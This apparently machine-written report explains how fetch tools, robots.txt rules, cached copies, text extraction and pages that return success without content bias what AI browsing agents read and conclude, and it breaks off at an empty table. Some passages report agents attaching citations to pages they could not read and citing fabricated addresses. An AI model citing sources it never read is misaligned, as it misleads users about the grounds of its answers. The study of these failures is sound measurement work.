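# How tool and access limits bias what AI browsing agents conclude

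## How a browsing agent gets its evidence, and when missing evidence biases an answer

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages with software tools and writes an answer from what it reads. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity can all work this way, and so do the slower "deep research" products that compile reports from many sources. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. On its network, the page downloads that AI assistants made to answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold over 2025.

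A good deal of evidence never reaches a browsing agent. Some publishers charge for their pages, some sites block bots, search engines leave some pages out of their indexes, and some pages are lost in conversion to text. An access filter is any feature of the tools or the web that determines which evidence reaches the model. It is easy to show that such filters exist, but harder to tell whether they bias answers in a particular direction, because that depends on what the missing pages contain as well as how many there are.

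### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks whether a four-day working week reduces staff turnover. The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for a search function developers can attach to Claude, gives current or changing information as a reason to search and established facts as a reason to answer directly. If the model does search, the pages it finds depend on how it words the query, so "four-day week benefits" will bring back different pages from "four-day week turnover trial". The developer may also have restricted the search with a list of permitted or forbidden sites, or with a cap on the number of searches. Failed searches count against that cap. Anthropic estimates that a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, so a low cap probably does most harm where the evidence is scattered.

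A search service then matches the query against its search index, the stored collection of pages, and cannot return a page outside it. It returns a ranked list of titles and addresses, usually with a snippet, a short extract from each page. The order of the results alone can change an answer. Gaps in the index are hard to notice from the list. Anthropic's tool returns an empty list when nothing matches, but *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that semantic search, which ranks passages by closeness of meaning, always returns its top passages, even when the index doesn't contain the answer.

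The model chooses which results to open, and sometimes opens none. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the snippets, and that these answers are more likely to be out of date and to carry unfaithful citations. When the researchers gave the models the relevant evidence directly, failures became less common but did not disappear. Some errors that seem to come from limited access therefore come from how the model reads the evidence, and better tools would not fix them.

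To open a page, the model calls a fetch tool, which downloads the page and converts it into text. Most of the familiar filters apply at this step: paywalls, bot rules, server errors, unsupported formats, and pages whose text appears only after a script has run. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also describes a less obvious filter, a security rule that lets the tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either in the user's message or in an earlier search or fetch result. Even if a model remembers the exact address of a relevant turnover study, it cannot open the study unless the address has appeared in one of those places. A page missing from the search index may therefore be impossible to fetch as well.

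Limits on volume still apply at the last step, when the model writes its answer. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a standard budget for the text that a search run may return, which developers can lift for research that has to inspect many pages. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), an audit of deep research agents, distinguishes selection by exposure (what the search turned up), by choice of document and by when the agent stopped reading. Earlier evidence shapes later queries, so an early skew can reinforce itself. According to the audit, nobody can tell from the finished report alone which kind of selection shifted the conclusion. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the full list of addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, but neither list includes pages that the agent never found.

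### Crawlers and fetchers

Two kinds of bot gather evidence for browsing agents, and public discussion often confuses them. A crawler collects pages in bulk before anyone asks a question, either to train a model or to build a search index. A fetcher opens a page because a user has just asked a question. Each bot identifies itself to websites with a name, called its user agent. A site can use a file called robots.txt to set which pages each named bot may read, though compliance is voluntary. OpenAI's overview of its crawlers and Anthropic's help page for site owners describe similar sets of bots.

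| Purpose | OpenAI's bot | Anthropic's bot | What a block in robots.txt does, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Signals that the site's content should stay out of training data |
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | OpenAI: the site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, except as a navigational link. Anthropic: the site may become less visible in results |
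| One user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | OpenAI: the rules "may not apply". Anthropic: Claude cannot retrieve the page for the user |

Blocking only the training crawlers therefore doesn't opt a site out of today's searches. Blocking the index crawler takes effect earlier than blocking the fetcher, and can leave the model with no indication that the page exists.

AI companies disagree about whether fetchers should obey robots.txt. OpenAI reasons that the file may not apply because a person initiates the visit. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity takes the same view and that its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, while Anthropic states that all its bots respect the file. Chen and colleagues checked this by running two websites and logging every request. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while ChatGPT-User never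 requested it. The researchers could not attribute any robots.txt requests to xAI, the maker of Grok, whose fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. The test sites allowed every bot on every page, so the logs show which fetchers check the file but not what they do when it forbids a visit. Still, the same robots.txt file can probably remove a page from Claude's evidence and leave it in ChatGPT's.

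### Coverage loss and access bias

Coverage loss is the share of relevant evidence that the agent could not find or read. Access bias is the shift in an answer that arises because the unread evidence differs from the evidence read. ("Answer" here means what the agent states, with the confidence it states. Where the word "belief" comes up it means the same, with no claim about inner states.)

Missing evidence is easily confused with biased evidence. *What you see is all there is* (2025), an essay by a psychologist, argues that AI research tools cannot reach paywalled journalism and journal articles, and that they present a partial picture as a complete one. The point about coverage is sound, since paywalls can halve what an agent finds. The essay also argues that the openly available sources are worse on average because open-access publishing has weaker quality control. The case for access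 bias depends on this claim, which may be right, but the essay does not measure the difference in quality.

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this problem, with people who do not answer a questionnaire in place of pages that do not open. Bose (2001), in *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, gives the bias as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the expected difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' estimates. For web sources it becomes:

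**average among readable sources − average among all sources = unreadable share × (average among readable sources − average among unreadable sources)**

Let *m* be the share of sources the agent can't read, *R* the average over the sources it can read, and *U* the average over those it can't. The average over all sources is (1 − *m*)*R* + *mU*, and subtracting that from *R* leaves *m*(*R* − *U*).

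Suppose 100 sources bear on the four-day week. The search index holds 80 of them, and the fetch tool can open three quarters of those, so the agent can read 60 of the 100. (The shares retained at each step multiply, just as Bose multiplies the share of schools that join a survey by the share of their pupils who complete it.) Thirty of the 60 readable sources support the claim that turnover falls, as do 8 of the 40 unreadable ones. An agent that reads everything it can therefore finds 50% support, when the true figure is 38%. The 12-point gap equals the unreadable share (0.4) times the 30-point difference in support between readable sources (50%) and unreadable ones (20%).

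If 20 of the 40 unreadable sources support the claim instead of 8, the total is 50 out of 100 and the gap is zero. It would still be zero with 90 sources unreadable, as long as half of those 90 and half of the readable ten supported the claim. An agent with ten sources is more exposed to chance than an agent with sixty, but chance can shift the answer in either direction. When few sources are unreadable, the gap has to be small: if 5% are unreadable, it cannot exceed five points. If 40% are unreadable and the agent knows nothing about them, it can place the true level of support only somewhere between 30% (none of them agree) and 70% (all of them do).

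Surveys show that the two parts of the formula can be only weakly connected. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. It also reports a comparison of two surveys with response rates of 25% and 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by four to eight points on the other seven.

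Sometimes, however, the difference is large. The lecture notes *Effects of Nonresponse* use a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers in which the number of trees was known even for growers who never replied. The 1,277 who replied averaged about 385 trees and the 1,839 who did not averaged 290, so the replies overstated the true average of 329 by about 56 trees. The formula gives the same result when the share who did not reply (0.59) is multiplied by the difference between the two averages (95 trees).

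It is uncertain how far the empirical finding applies to the web. The algebra holds for any collection of sources. But people ignore questionnaires for many reasons, many of them unrelated to the question, whereas publishers lock pages for commercial and editorial reasons that could well be related to what the pages contain. The formula also counts every source equally, while an agent may give one good trial more weight than twenty blog posts, or need only a single page that holds the answer. If it needs only one page, an average is of little use, and what matters is whether the agent got that page.

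### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether anyone can correct for the gap without opening the locked pages depends on why those pages are missing. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain the standard but confusing statistical terms for this in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* Data are missing completely at random when the missing values are a random subset of the whole, as they would be if a server failed on every tenth request regardless of the page. "Missing at random" is a weaker condition. The missing values may differ systematically from the rest, but other information the researcher has fully explains the difference. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* (2013) gives the example of a calculus course in which students with low scores on the first test tend to drop out before the second. If dropping out depends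 only on the first score, then chance determines which students with the same first score are missing.

Suppose the 60 readable sources out of the 100 are 30 company web pages, 24 of which support the claim, and 30 journal articles, 6 of which do. All 40 unreadable sources are journal articles, and 8 of them support it. Journal articles then support the claim 20% of the time whether or not they are open, and the bias arises only because they make up too small a share of the readable set. An agent that knew the full collection held 30 company pages and 70 journal articles could weight the two rates (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%) and get the correct 38% without opening any locked articles. But if 20 of the locked articles never entered the search index, the agent wouldn't know about them, so it would count 50 journal articles instead of 70 and get 42.5%.

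Data are missing not at random when the chance of being missing depends on the unseen values themselves, even after accounting for everything visible. Suppose none of the 40 locked articles supports the claim, while 20% of the open ones still do. The true share is now 30%, but the same weighting still gives 38%, and nothing in the readable pages reveals the error. *A survey on missing data in machine learning* (2021) says this situation is usually impossible to handle because the remedy depends on data nobody has seen.

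The National Research Council's chapter gives an example of each kind. In a 2005 survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting the answers by sex fixed the problem. The usual weights could not fix surveys of volunteering, because volunteers are more likely to answer surveys than other people in the same demographic group. A publisher that charged for original investigations and gave away rewritten press releases would create the second kind of gap, because free and locked pages from the same outlet would differ in exactly the respect that matters.

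Any documented case of restricted access raises three questions: what was lost, whether it differed from what remained, and whether the answer changed. Medical reviewers follow a similar sequence. The protocol *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results* (2020) describes ROB-ME, a tool with which reviewers first check whether results are unavailable for the studies in a meta-analysis, and then whether their absence is likely to bias the meta-analysis.

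A count of failed searches and downloads partly answers the first question, but it misses pages the agent never knew about. Answering the second requires someone with fuller access to read at least a sample of what the agent could not. The US education statistics agency, NCES, has a similar rule for its own surveys. Its *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* requires staff to obtain estimates for nonrespondents as well as respondents before release if the response rate is below 85%.

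Answering the third question requires running the agent with and without the missing material, because a shift in the evidence may not change the verdict. If the share of sources supporting a claim falls from 50% to 38%, the verdict changes from "the evidence is evenly divided" to "most sources do not support this". After an equal fall from 90% to 78%, an agent would probably still report that most sources agree.

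## What AI companies' fetch tools read from a page

A fetch tool can download a whole page but pass only part of it to the model. Chen and colleagues, who used server logs to find which fetchers request robots.txt, also measured how much of each page reached the model. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026 they tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. They tested Google's tool, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mainly on public websites because it behaved erratically on their own sites. They also ran some tests by hand in ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

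The researchers filled test pages with ordinary prose and planted codes that nobody could guess. Longer pages had codes at five known depths, from the first line to near the end. Each question gave the model a page's address and asked it to quote a code. A correct quotation proves that the part of the page containing the code reached the model. Each address also carried a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could match requests in their server logs to questions even when a fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser. If the log showed a download but the answer lacked the code, the tool had lost the text after fetching it. If the answer contained the code but the log showed no new download, the tool had used a stored copy. The researchers ran most tests at least three times and on two servers, one behind Cloudflare's network and one with no intermediary.

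Planted codes measure coverage loss but not access bias, because a code doesn't support any side of a question. The study therefore shows which text a model received, and leaves open whether its conclusions on real questions are biased. Both test sites were also new domains, which the companies may treat differently from established ones. The models were not the companies' strongest, though the fetch tools probably account for most of the results, regardless of the model.

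### Text lost after the download

The researchers first served the same text in eight file formats. All three services downloaded every file. Anthropic's and xAI's tools could use all eight formats, but OpenAI's tool could use only HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF, and rejected Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files. The researchers then served the same file under five different Content-Type headers, the labels that servers use to declare a file's format. OpenAI's tool read the file when the label said HTML or plain text, and rejected it when the label said Markdown, XML or CSV. A server setting can therefore keep an OpenAI agent from reading a document that its tool could otherwise read.

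Results were similar on public websites, where OpenAI's tool refused 98% of XML files and read 95% of plain-text files. This probably matters little for most questions, since articles are normally in HTML. CSV, a simple format for data tables, could matter more to an agent looking for official statistics. But the researchers found no CSV files among those announced by the popular sites they sampled, so the loss may be limited to specialised sources.

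Text supplied by JavaScript is a more common problem. Many sites send a nearly empty page and a script that fills in the text once the page is open. A static fetch downloads the page's source without running its scripts, while a rendered fetch opens the page in a browser engine and runs them. To test which kind the companies use, the researchers put one code in plain HTML and delivered the others through scripts. Two versions of the page scrambled the codes so that only running the script would reveal them, and two others included them in readable form inside script blocks. No service returned any of the codes delivered through scripts, and none requested the separate script file that one version needed.

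The tools therefore appear to make static fetches and strip script blocks before passing the page to the model. Stripping these blocks also removes JSON-LD, structured data that describes a page to search engines and other software. About 40% of the popular homepages that the researchers checked contain JSON-LD. It often repeats what is visible on the page, so the figure probably overstates the loss. The test also doesn't show how often ordinary pages arrive without their main text.

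OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools returned every code on pages from 4 KB to 2 MB. xAI's tool did so only up to 512 KB. On pages of 1 MB and 2 MB, it returned only the codes in roughly the first half megabyte, although the server had sent the whole page, and its answers gave no sign of the cut. The median public homepage in the study was 158 KB, so the cut mainly affects long reports, court judgments and large tables. In such documents, summaries come first and limitations, appendices and dissenting opinions come late. A cut at a fixed length could therefore bias an agent towards a document's headline claims, though the study did not test this.

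Reading whole pages is expensive because companies charge by the token, a piece of text. Anthropic's tool used about 760,000 tokens to read a 2 MB page. Anthropic lets developers cap the amount of text per page. The researchers didn't set a cap, and a developer who does will presumably lose the ends of long pages too.

On 90 public homepages, Anthropic's tool returned no copy for 21%, mostly because it refused to fetch the site. xAI's model reported that it could not read the page in 46% of its answers, and OpenAI's did so in 13%. xAI still attached a citation to the page in nearly every answer, including those reporting a failure, so a citation is poor evidence that the agent read the source.

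All 90 sites permitted the companies' fetchers in robots.txt, so the file cannot explain these refusals. Anthropic's fetcher keeps its copy of the file for about an hour, so a new rule forbidding fetchers can take that long to affect it. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested robots.txt, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these two companies do not honour it. That is reasonable, although a company could in principle apply a copy that its index crawler had collected earlier. Of the ten consumer apps, one clearly requested the file before its first page and five did not. The other four gave no clear result or fetched no page.

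A site would also struggle to block xAI's fetcher by other means, because its browser-like requests came from 7,774 addresses across about 1,260 networks. How much these differences skew the evidence depends on how many sites, and which ones, set robots.txt rules.

### Old copies and stored failures

Several services keep a copy of each page they fetch and use it for later questions, including questions from other customers. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's developer tools shared copies between accounts in every completed trial, as did the consumer apps ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. Three other consumer apps, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI, downloaded the page again for each question.

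To find out how long a copy lasts, the researchers asked about a page, changed it, and later asked for a code that only the new version contained. They also asked for the current value of eight public counters, such as the length of a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. Each counter only rises, so the number in an answer shows how old the information is. In a third test, they repaired a page that had returned an error and asked about it again.

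| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a changed test page began to reach answers | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |
| Typical age of values from public counters | About 1 hour | About 11 hours | About 8 hours |
| Behaviour after the repair of a broken page | No new request for about 25 minutes; after that, 70% of answers still quoted the error | No new request for up to about 11 hours | Read the repaired page promptly after a "forbidden" or "unavailable" error; never after "not found" |

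Google's answers about the counters were almost always current. Anthropic's tool reports when it fetched each page, so the age of its copies can also be measured on ordinary pages. The 90 homepages all change often, yet the tool's copy was over an hour old in 65% of cases and over a week old in 7%.

Even when OpenAI's fetcher had just downloaded the new version of a page, about 60% of the answers still used the old one. The researchers guess that the tool answers from its stored copy while the download refreshes that copy for the next question. If so, the first person to ask after a change gets the old page and the next person gets the new one.

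Suppose a newspaper reports at 9:50 that a factory fire has injured 40 people, and one user's question leads all three services to store the page. At 10:00 the newspaper corrects the number to 14. A second user who asks at 10:10 can still get 40 from any of the services. By 10:30 OpenAI's tool will download the corrected page, but the tests suggest that more than half of its answers would still give the old number then. xAI's and Anthropic's tools could still give 40 the next morning. The newspaper's log would record that OpenAI had fetched the correction, but not which number the user got.

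Old copies can also change the balance among several sources. Suppose ten newspapers reported 40 injured and six have since corrected it to 14. An agent that reads the current pages finds six sources for 14 and four for 40. If it gets old copies of three of the six corrected pages, it finds three for 14 and seven for 40, which reverses a verdict based on the majority. Every page opened without an error, so counting failed downloads would not detect the problem. Because a stored copy can contain only an earlier version of a page, this kind of loss predictably favours first reports over corrections.

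Publishers can do little to stop these tools from reading old copies of their pages. Websites use an instruction called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a page. The researchers tried 19 settings, and none changed how OpenAI's or xAI's tools behaved. Anthropic's tool also ignored the instruction until mid-October 2026, when it began downloading pages marked "no-store" again for every question, though not consistently on public sites. Developers can request a fresh copy from Anthropic's newest fetch tool, but the app doesn't show ordinary users how old a copy is.

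When a fetch tool stores a failed request, the page is missing from its answers. Anthropic's tool usually made a single request and did not retry if it failed, so a fault lasting a few seconds could keep a page out of its answers for hours. OpenAI's tool retried after a server error, usually making three or four requests in all. If such faults were random, they would reduce coverage without biasing answers. But servers often fail under heavy traffic, so the pages missing after a major event could be the ones most people were trying to read.

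### Source text, accessibility tree and screenshot

The tools in the study all give the model text from a static fetch. Other agents operate a real browser, which runs the page's scripts and so recovers the text that a static fetch misses. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts these agents by whether they mainly present the page to the model as source text, an accessibility tree or a screenshot.

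The source text is the page's HTML, or the structured version of it that the browser holds in memory. Browser Use, an open-source agent, reads this text. It can include text that is hidden, off-screen or in small print, so an agent may read things a human visitor would overlook. But the source can be very long. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, shows a single form field that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) note in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that a full page can exceed a million tokens. Developers therefore usually shorten the source before passing it to the model, which can remove evidence.

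Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, an outline of the page for screen readers that lists headings, links, buttons and their labels. The form field in Vardanyan's example takes only two lines in this tree. But the tree depends on developers labelling page elements properly, and many don't. It also omits most of the layout. Programs such as Google Sheets and Figma draw their contents onto a canvas, so individual items appear in neither the tree nor the page source.

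OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use tools for Claude and Gemini rely on screenshots, which show the page much as a person would see it, including charts and photographs. The agent has to scroll to see text further down the page and click to see the contents of a collapsed menu. A screenshot may therefore omit a footnote in a collapsed panel even though it is in the page's source, but it may also show values from a chart published as a picture that the source doesn't contain.

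Several experiments have given models the same tasks while changing only the format of the page. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave models 330 workplace tasks on a business software platform. With full HTML instead of the accessibility tree, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% to 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and it more often tried to use page elements that did not exist. On the 40 tasks that involved reading charts, GPT-5.1 completed about ten more with HTML and Claude about five more. Ten other tasks involved searching a knowledge base, which is closest to what a browsing agent does when it looks for an answer. GPT-5.1 completed one more of these with HTML, and Claude completed the same number.

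Small models can do very badly with screenshots. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built imitation encyclopedia, news and shopping sites, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Qwen3-VL 8B completed 24.3% of the tasks from HTML and 0.6% from plain screenshots. The tasks required clicking and typing as well as reading, so the gap is weak evidence of how well the model understood what was on the page.

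Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PIXELRAG*, come closer to isolating the effect of how a page is read. They stored the whole of English Wikipedia both as extracted text and as screenshots, retrieved three pieces for each question, and gave them to a small model to answer from. On short factual questions, the screenshot system scored 78.8% and the text system 71.6%. When the answer was in a table, they scored 75.8% and 66.7% respectively. One question was how many shots on target Inter had in the 2010 Champions League final. Text extraction had reduced the table of match statistics to empty dividers, so the text collection did not contain the answer (seven).

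Most of that advantage came from finding the right passage. When the researchers replaced each retrieved screenshot with the text recognised in it, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on the factual questions, but by 5.8 points, from 70.3% to 64.5%, on questions about images in news articles. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, later added a second ranking step to both systems, and the overall difference shrank to between −0.4 and +2.6 points. Screenshots therefore seem to have little advantage for facts stated in words once the search is good, though they help more when the fact is in a picture.

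Studies of charts and images had similar results. *Meet Your New Client* (2025) tested AI models on market research reports that software had converted to text. Accuracy was above 90% for questions about prose and, with most converters, about tables. It was lower for diagrams and varied widely for data charts. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) has 169 questions that require visual evidence from the web. Models did better on them when they also had image search tools.

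If a table survives conversion, no format seems to be best for every model. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables from telecoms documents, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 85.6% of questions correctly from HTML and 77.2% from images of the same tables. *TABVERSE* (2026) found no consistent advantage for text over images, and hardly any difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The choice between text formats can also matter. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents did better with tables in HTML than in Markdown, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better with Markdown.

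A page's content often does not survive text extraction intact. Hua and colleagues took 5,883 questions that a Wikipedia page could answer, marked the supporting fragments on the page, and checked whether each fragment was still there after extraction. Extraction lost 1% of the fragments from paragraphs, 16% of those from table cells and 40% of those from figure captions. Among the table cells that came through word for word, 31% were separated from their column headings. In one case, the extractor dropped the names of the producers of *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* but kept the director's name from the same table. When asked who produced the film, the model gave the director's name instead of reporting that it had no answer.

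The uneven losses may cause access bias, because prose and tables often give different information. A company report may describe strong growth in its opening paragraphs but show a loss in its accounts, and the opening paragraphs are much more likely to reach the model. Hua and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so it is unknown whether the wrong answers tend to match the prose.

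## Pages that report success but deliver no content

Every response from a web server includes a status code. A 404 means the server has no page at that address, a 403 means it refuses access, and a 200 means the request succeeded. Software often treats a 200 as proof that the page arrived, but a server can send any text with that code, including a robot check or a notice that the page no longer exists. A fetch tool that relies on the code alone passes that text to the model as though it were the source.

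Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often pages report success but deliver no content, and how far this can distort a conclusion. Over three days in October 2026, Zhang requested 10,307 addresses, including 7,293 for real pages. Of these pages, 4,795 came from AI-written answers in ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had checked whether the cited sources supported the claims. The other 2,498 came from 1,507 websites, most of them from a popularity ranking. The remaining 3,014 addresses were random, two on each of these sites, where no page should exist.

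Zhang fetched every real page twice, once statically and once rendered in the Chromium browser. The static results are closer to what commercial agents receive, since Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the fetch tools of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI run page scripts.

### What arrives with status 200

A language model sorted 4,560 static responses with status 200, including some from the random addresses, into seven types.

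| Type of response | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of an article or product page | 3,575 |
| Block page | A notice that the site does not support the visitor's location | 83 |
| Challenge | A captcha, or another check that the visitor is human | 159 |
| Shell | A shop page with menus and the word "Loading" in place of the products | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | The site's homepage, in place of the article requested | 341 |
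| Parked page | A hosting company's placeholder | 27 |
| Consent wall | A publisher's privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

Zhang counted every page type except content as unusable. A content page also counted as unusable if its static text contained less than half of the sentences and numbers in the rendered version. Few pages lost that much, and the median page kept 98.5%. But 17.3% lost more than a tenth, and nearly all of these still counted as usable, although the missing text could include the fact an agent needs.

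Of the 7,293 real pages, 60.2% returned status 200 to the static fetch, and 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. The 20.9% is probably too high, because the labelling model also flagged many usable pages. A second model, Claude, reviewed 300 responses from a fifth of the sites that Zhang had set aside for testing. On that subset, the review lowered the estimate from 25.5% to 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.3% to 27.7%. If the first model overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, about 16% of all status-200 responses would lack the main content.

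In a small human check, Zhang labelled 60 of the reviewed pages without seeing Claude's labels, could decide on 57 of them, and agreed with Claude on 47 of those. The ten disagreements were all settled in Claude's favour after a discussion, but Claude took part in it, so 47 out of 57 is the better measure of agreement.

The rates also depend on where and when the requests were made. Zhang used one location, and sites treat network addresses differently. Both the static and the rendered fetches identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a fetcher that identifies itself as an AI bot might get better or worse results.

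Of the sites that answered requests for random addresses, 13.1% returned status 200 for a page that does not exist, which engineers call a soft 404. The labelling model mistook 28 of these 172 responses for real content, because a homepage reads normally at any address. Soft 404s can hide invented citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimate that 3–13% of the addresses AI systems cite are fabricated. According to Zhang, their test relies on status codes. An invented address on a site with soft 404s would pass such a test, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

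### Which pages are lost

By the automatic labels, 26.3% of status-200 pages were unusable on the 10,000 most popular sites, 20.9% on sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000, and 16.4% on sites ranked 100,001 to one million. The share was 17.1% for popular sites that can supply pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that suits language models. It was lowest, at 9.8%, for pages that sites list for language models in a file called llms.txt, partly because Zhang chose only links already on record as working. Shells and partial pages were the main problem in all three popularity bands.

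For the sources cited in ExpertQA, the share was 23.2%. Block pages and challenges were more common there, at 8.2% of status-200 responses, and 67% of them came from four hosts: the document storage site Scribd and the scientific publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. In the test subset, 35 of MDPI's 36 status-200 pages were unusable.

This concentration can bias what an agent concludes, because losing several scientific publishers removes one kind of evidence. An agent with a medical question could miss the journal articles and still read the blogs that summarise them. If the shells were scattered over hundreds of unrelated shops and news sites, the agent would have less evidence, but that evidence would not necessarily be skewed. Paywalls don't explain all of the losses, since MDPI and BioMed Central publish open-access journals. Zhang did not test whether the lost articles reach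 different conclusions from the pages that remained.

In addition to these silent failures, 25.7% of the cited sources answered the static fetch with a code for refusal or too many requests, though an agent can at least tell from the code that those pages are missing. Only 52.1% returned status 200, and some of those responses were unusable, so the static fetch obtained usable text from about 40% of the cited pages.

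Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, found that 7–15% of the 10,000 most popular sites openly refused automated browsers, depending on the browser set-up. Refusal depended little on a site's popularity and much more on the company that carried its traffic. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% refused at least one of the four set-ups, compared with 26% of those on Akamai's. These refusals may have little connection with what a page argues, which would make them less likely to bias an answer. The count leaves out altered or empty pages returned with status 200. Of the 81 research papers they surveyed that relied on automated browsing, 83% did not discuss blocking.

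### How an unread page becomes evidence against a claim

Zhang used the ExpertQA sources to show how these failures can produce a false conclusion. The aim was to count the sources that had stopped supporting a claim because someone had rewritten the page. For each of 6,156 claim-source pairs, Zhang fetched the source again, and a language model compared the claim with the passage that had supported it in 2023 and with the best-matching part of the current page.

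In 1,254 pairs, the model judged that the 2023 passage supported the claim, and the page now returned status 200. If every 200 response counts as the real page, 274 of these sources appear to have stopped supporting their claims.

| | All status-200 pairs | Unusable response | Usable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,254 | 273 | 981 |
| Current text does not support the claim | 274 | 217 | 57 |
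| Share | 21.9% | 79% | 5.8% |

In 217 of the 274 apparent changes, the model had not seen the source. It had read an error, substitute or parked page in 96 cases, a block page or challenge in 73, and a shell or partial page in 48. Suppose a claim that a drug causes headaches cites a journal article behind a captcha. The captcha page does not mention headaches, so the model correctly answers that the text does not support the claim. The software then records that the article has changed, even though it may be unchanged. Excluding the unusable responses lowers the share of apparent changes from 21.9% to 5.8%.

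The survey formula, which multiplies the unusable share (22%) by the difference between unusable and usable responses (about 74 points), accounts for the 16-point gap. This error is worse than ordinary nonresponse because an unread page stays in the average, whereas a person who ignores a questionnaire drops out of it. In Zhang's test, 79% of the unusable responses counted against the claim.

The 5.8% covers only the pages that Zhang could read. Nobody knows how many of the other 273 sources still support their claims. Many of the error, substitute and parked pages probably replaced sources that have disappeared, so a reader who follows the citation will not find the evidence there either. Zhang counts such pages as dead links, which raises the share of dead addresses among the cited sources from 11.8% to 16.0%. The 21.9% therefore includes vanished and unreadable sources as well as rewritten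 ones.

The model that judged support also assigned the page labels, so its mistakes could affect the size of the gap. However, simple checks that use no language model also lowered the apparent rate, to 10.2%. Much of the apparent change therefore seems to have been false, though the exact share is less certain.

The error can also distort comparisons. Some of the systems behind ExpertQA found their sources through Google and others through Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. Among systems that retrieved sources before writing, 16.5% of the Google sources and 33.3% of the Sphere sources seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. With unusable pages removed, the figures were 5.3% and 6.2%. An evaluator who trusted the status codes would conclude that Sphere sources had stopped supporting their claims about twice as often as Google sources, when most of the difference came from how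 easily software could fetch the pages. The corrected figures are based on too few cases to show whether a small difference remains.

Current tests of AI citations can make the same mistake. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counts a link as working unless the request returns an HTTP error, times out or is blocked. A separate factual check gives a citation zero if the fetched text doesn't contain the claim. GPT-5.4 scored 100% for working links but only 47.7% for factual support. Unread pages probably explain only a small part of that gap, because 93.7% of its citations also passed a check that the page was on topic, which a captcha or error page would usually fail. A partial page, however, could pass that check and still lack the relevant fact.

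Zhang's judge could answer only yes, partial or no, whereas a browsing agent may recognise a challenge, such as a captcha, and look elsewhere. But agents may not notice every failure. When Zhang asked another model, Qwen3-32B, to identify the type of response, it recognised 11 of 12 challenges as unusable but only a third of 48 shells. More capable models may do better. Still, a page with a plausible title and menus but no article seems easier to mistake for a source than a challenge does.

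### Using a browser only when needed

A rendered fetch recovers many of these pages, but it is slow because it has to wait for scripts to load the text. In Zhang's test, the median rendered fetch took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median static fetch. Zhang looked for quick ways to detect that a static fetch had failed, so that a tool could open a browser only for those pages.

The best combination of simple checks flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the server had redirected a specific address to the homepage, or if the text resembled the site's response to a random address. In the reviewed sample, these checks caught 86% of unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of usable ones. The sample included random addresses, which are easy to catch. On real pages alone, the checks caught 79% of unusable responses, and the length check by itself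 did about as well. Most of the unusable responses that the combined checks missed were shells with enough menu text to pass for an article.

A text classifier trained on the labelled pages caught 91% of the unusable responses, but its false-alarm rate was 13% overall and 27% on usable cited sources. A false alarm slows the tool down if it responds by opening a browser. If the tool discards the page instead, the classifier becomes a new filter that blocks access to usable pages.

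Zhang then simulated four policies on 920 pages that had returned status 200, using the automatic labels to decide which pages were usable.

| Policy | Usable content obtained | Unusable static text passed on | Pages rendered | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
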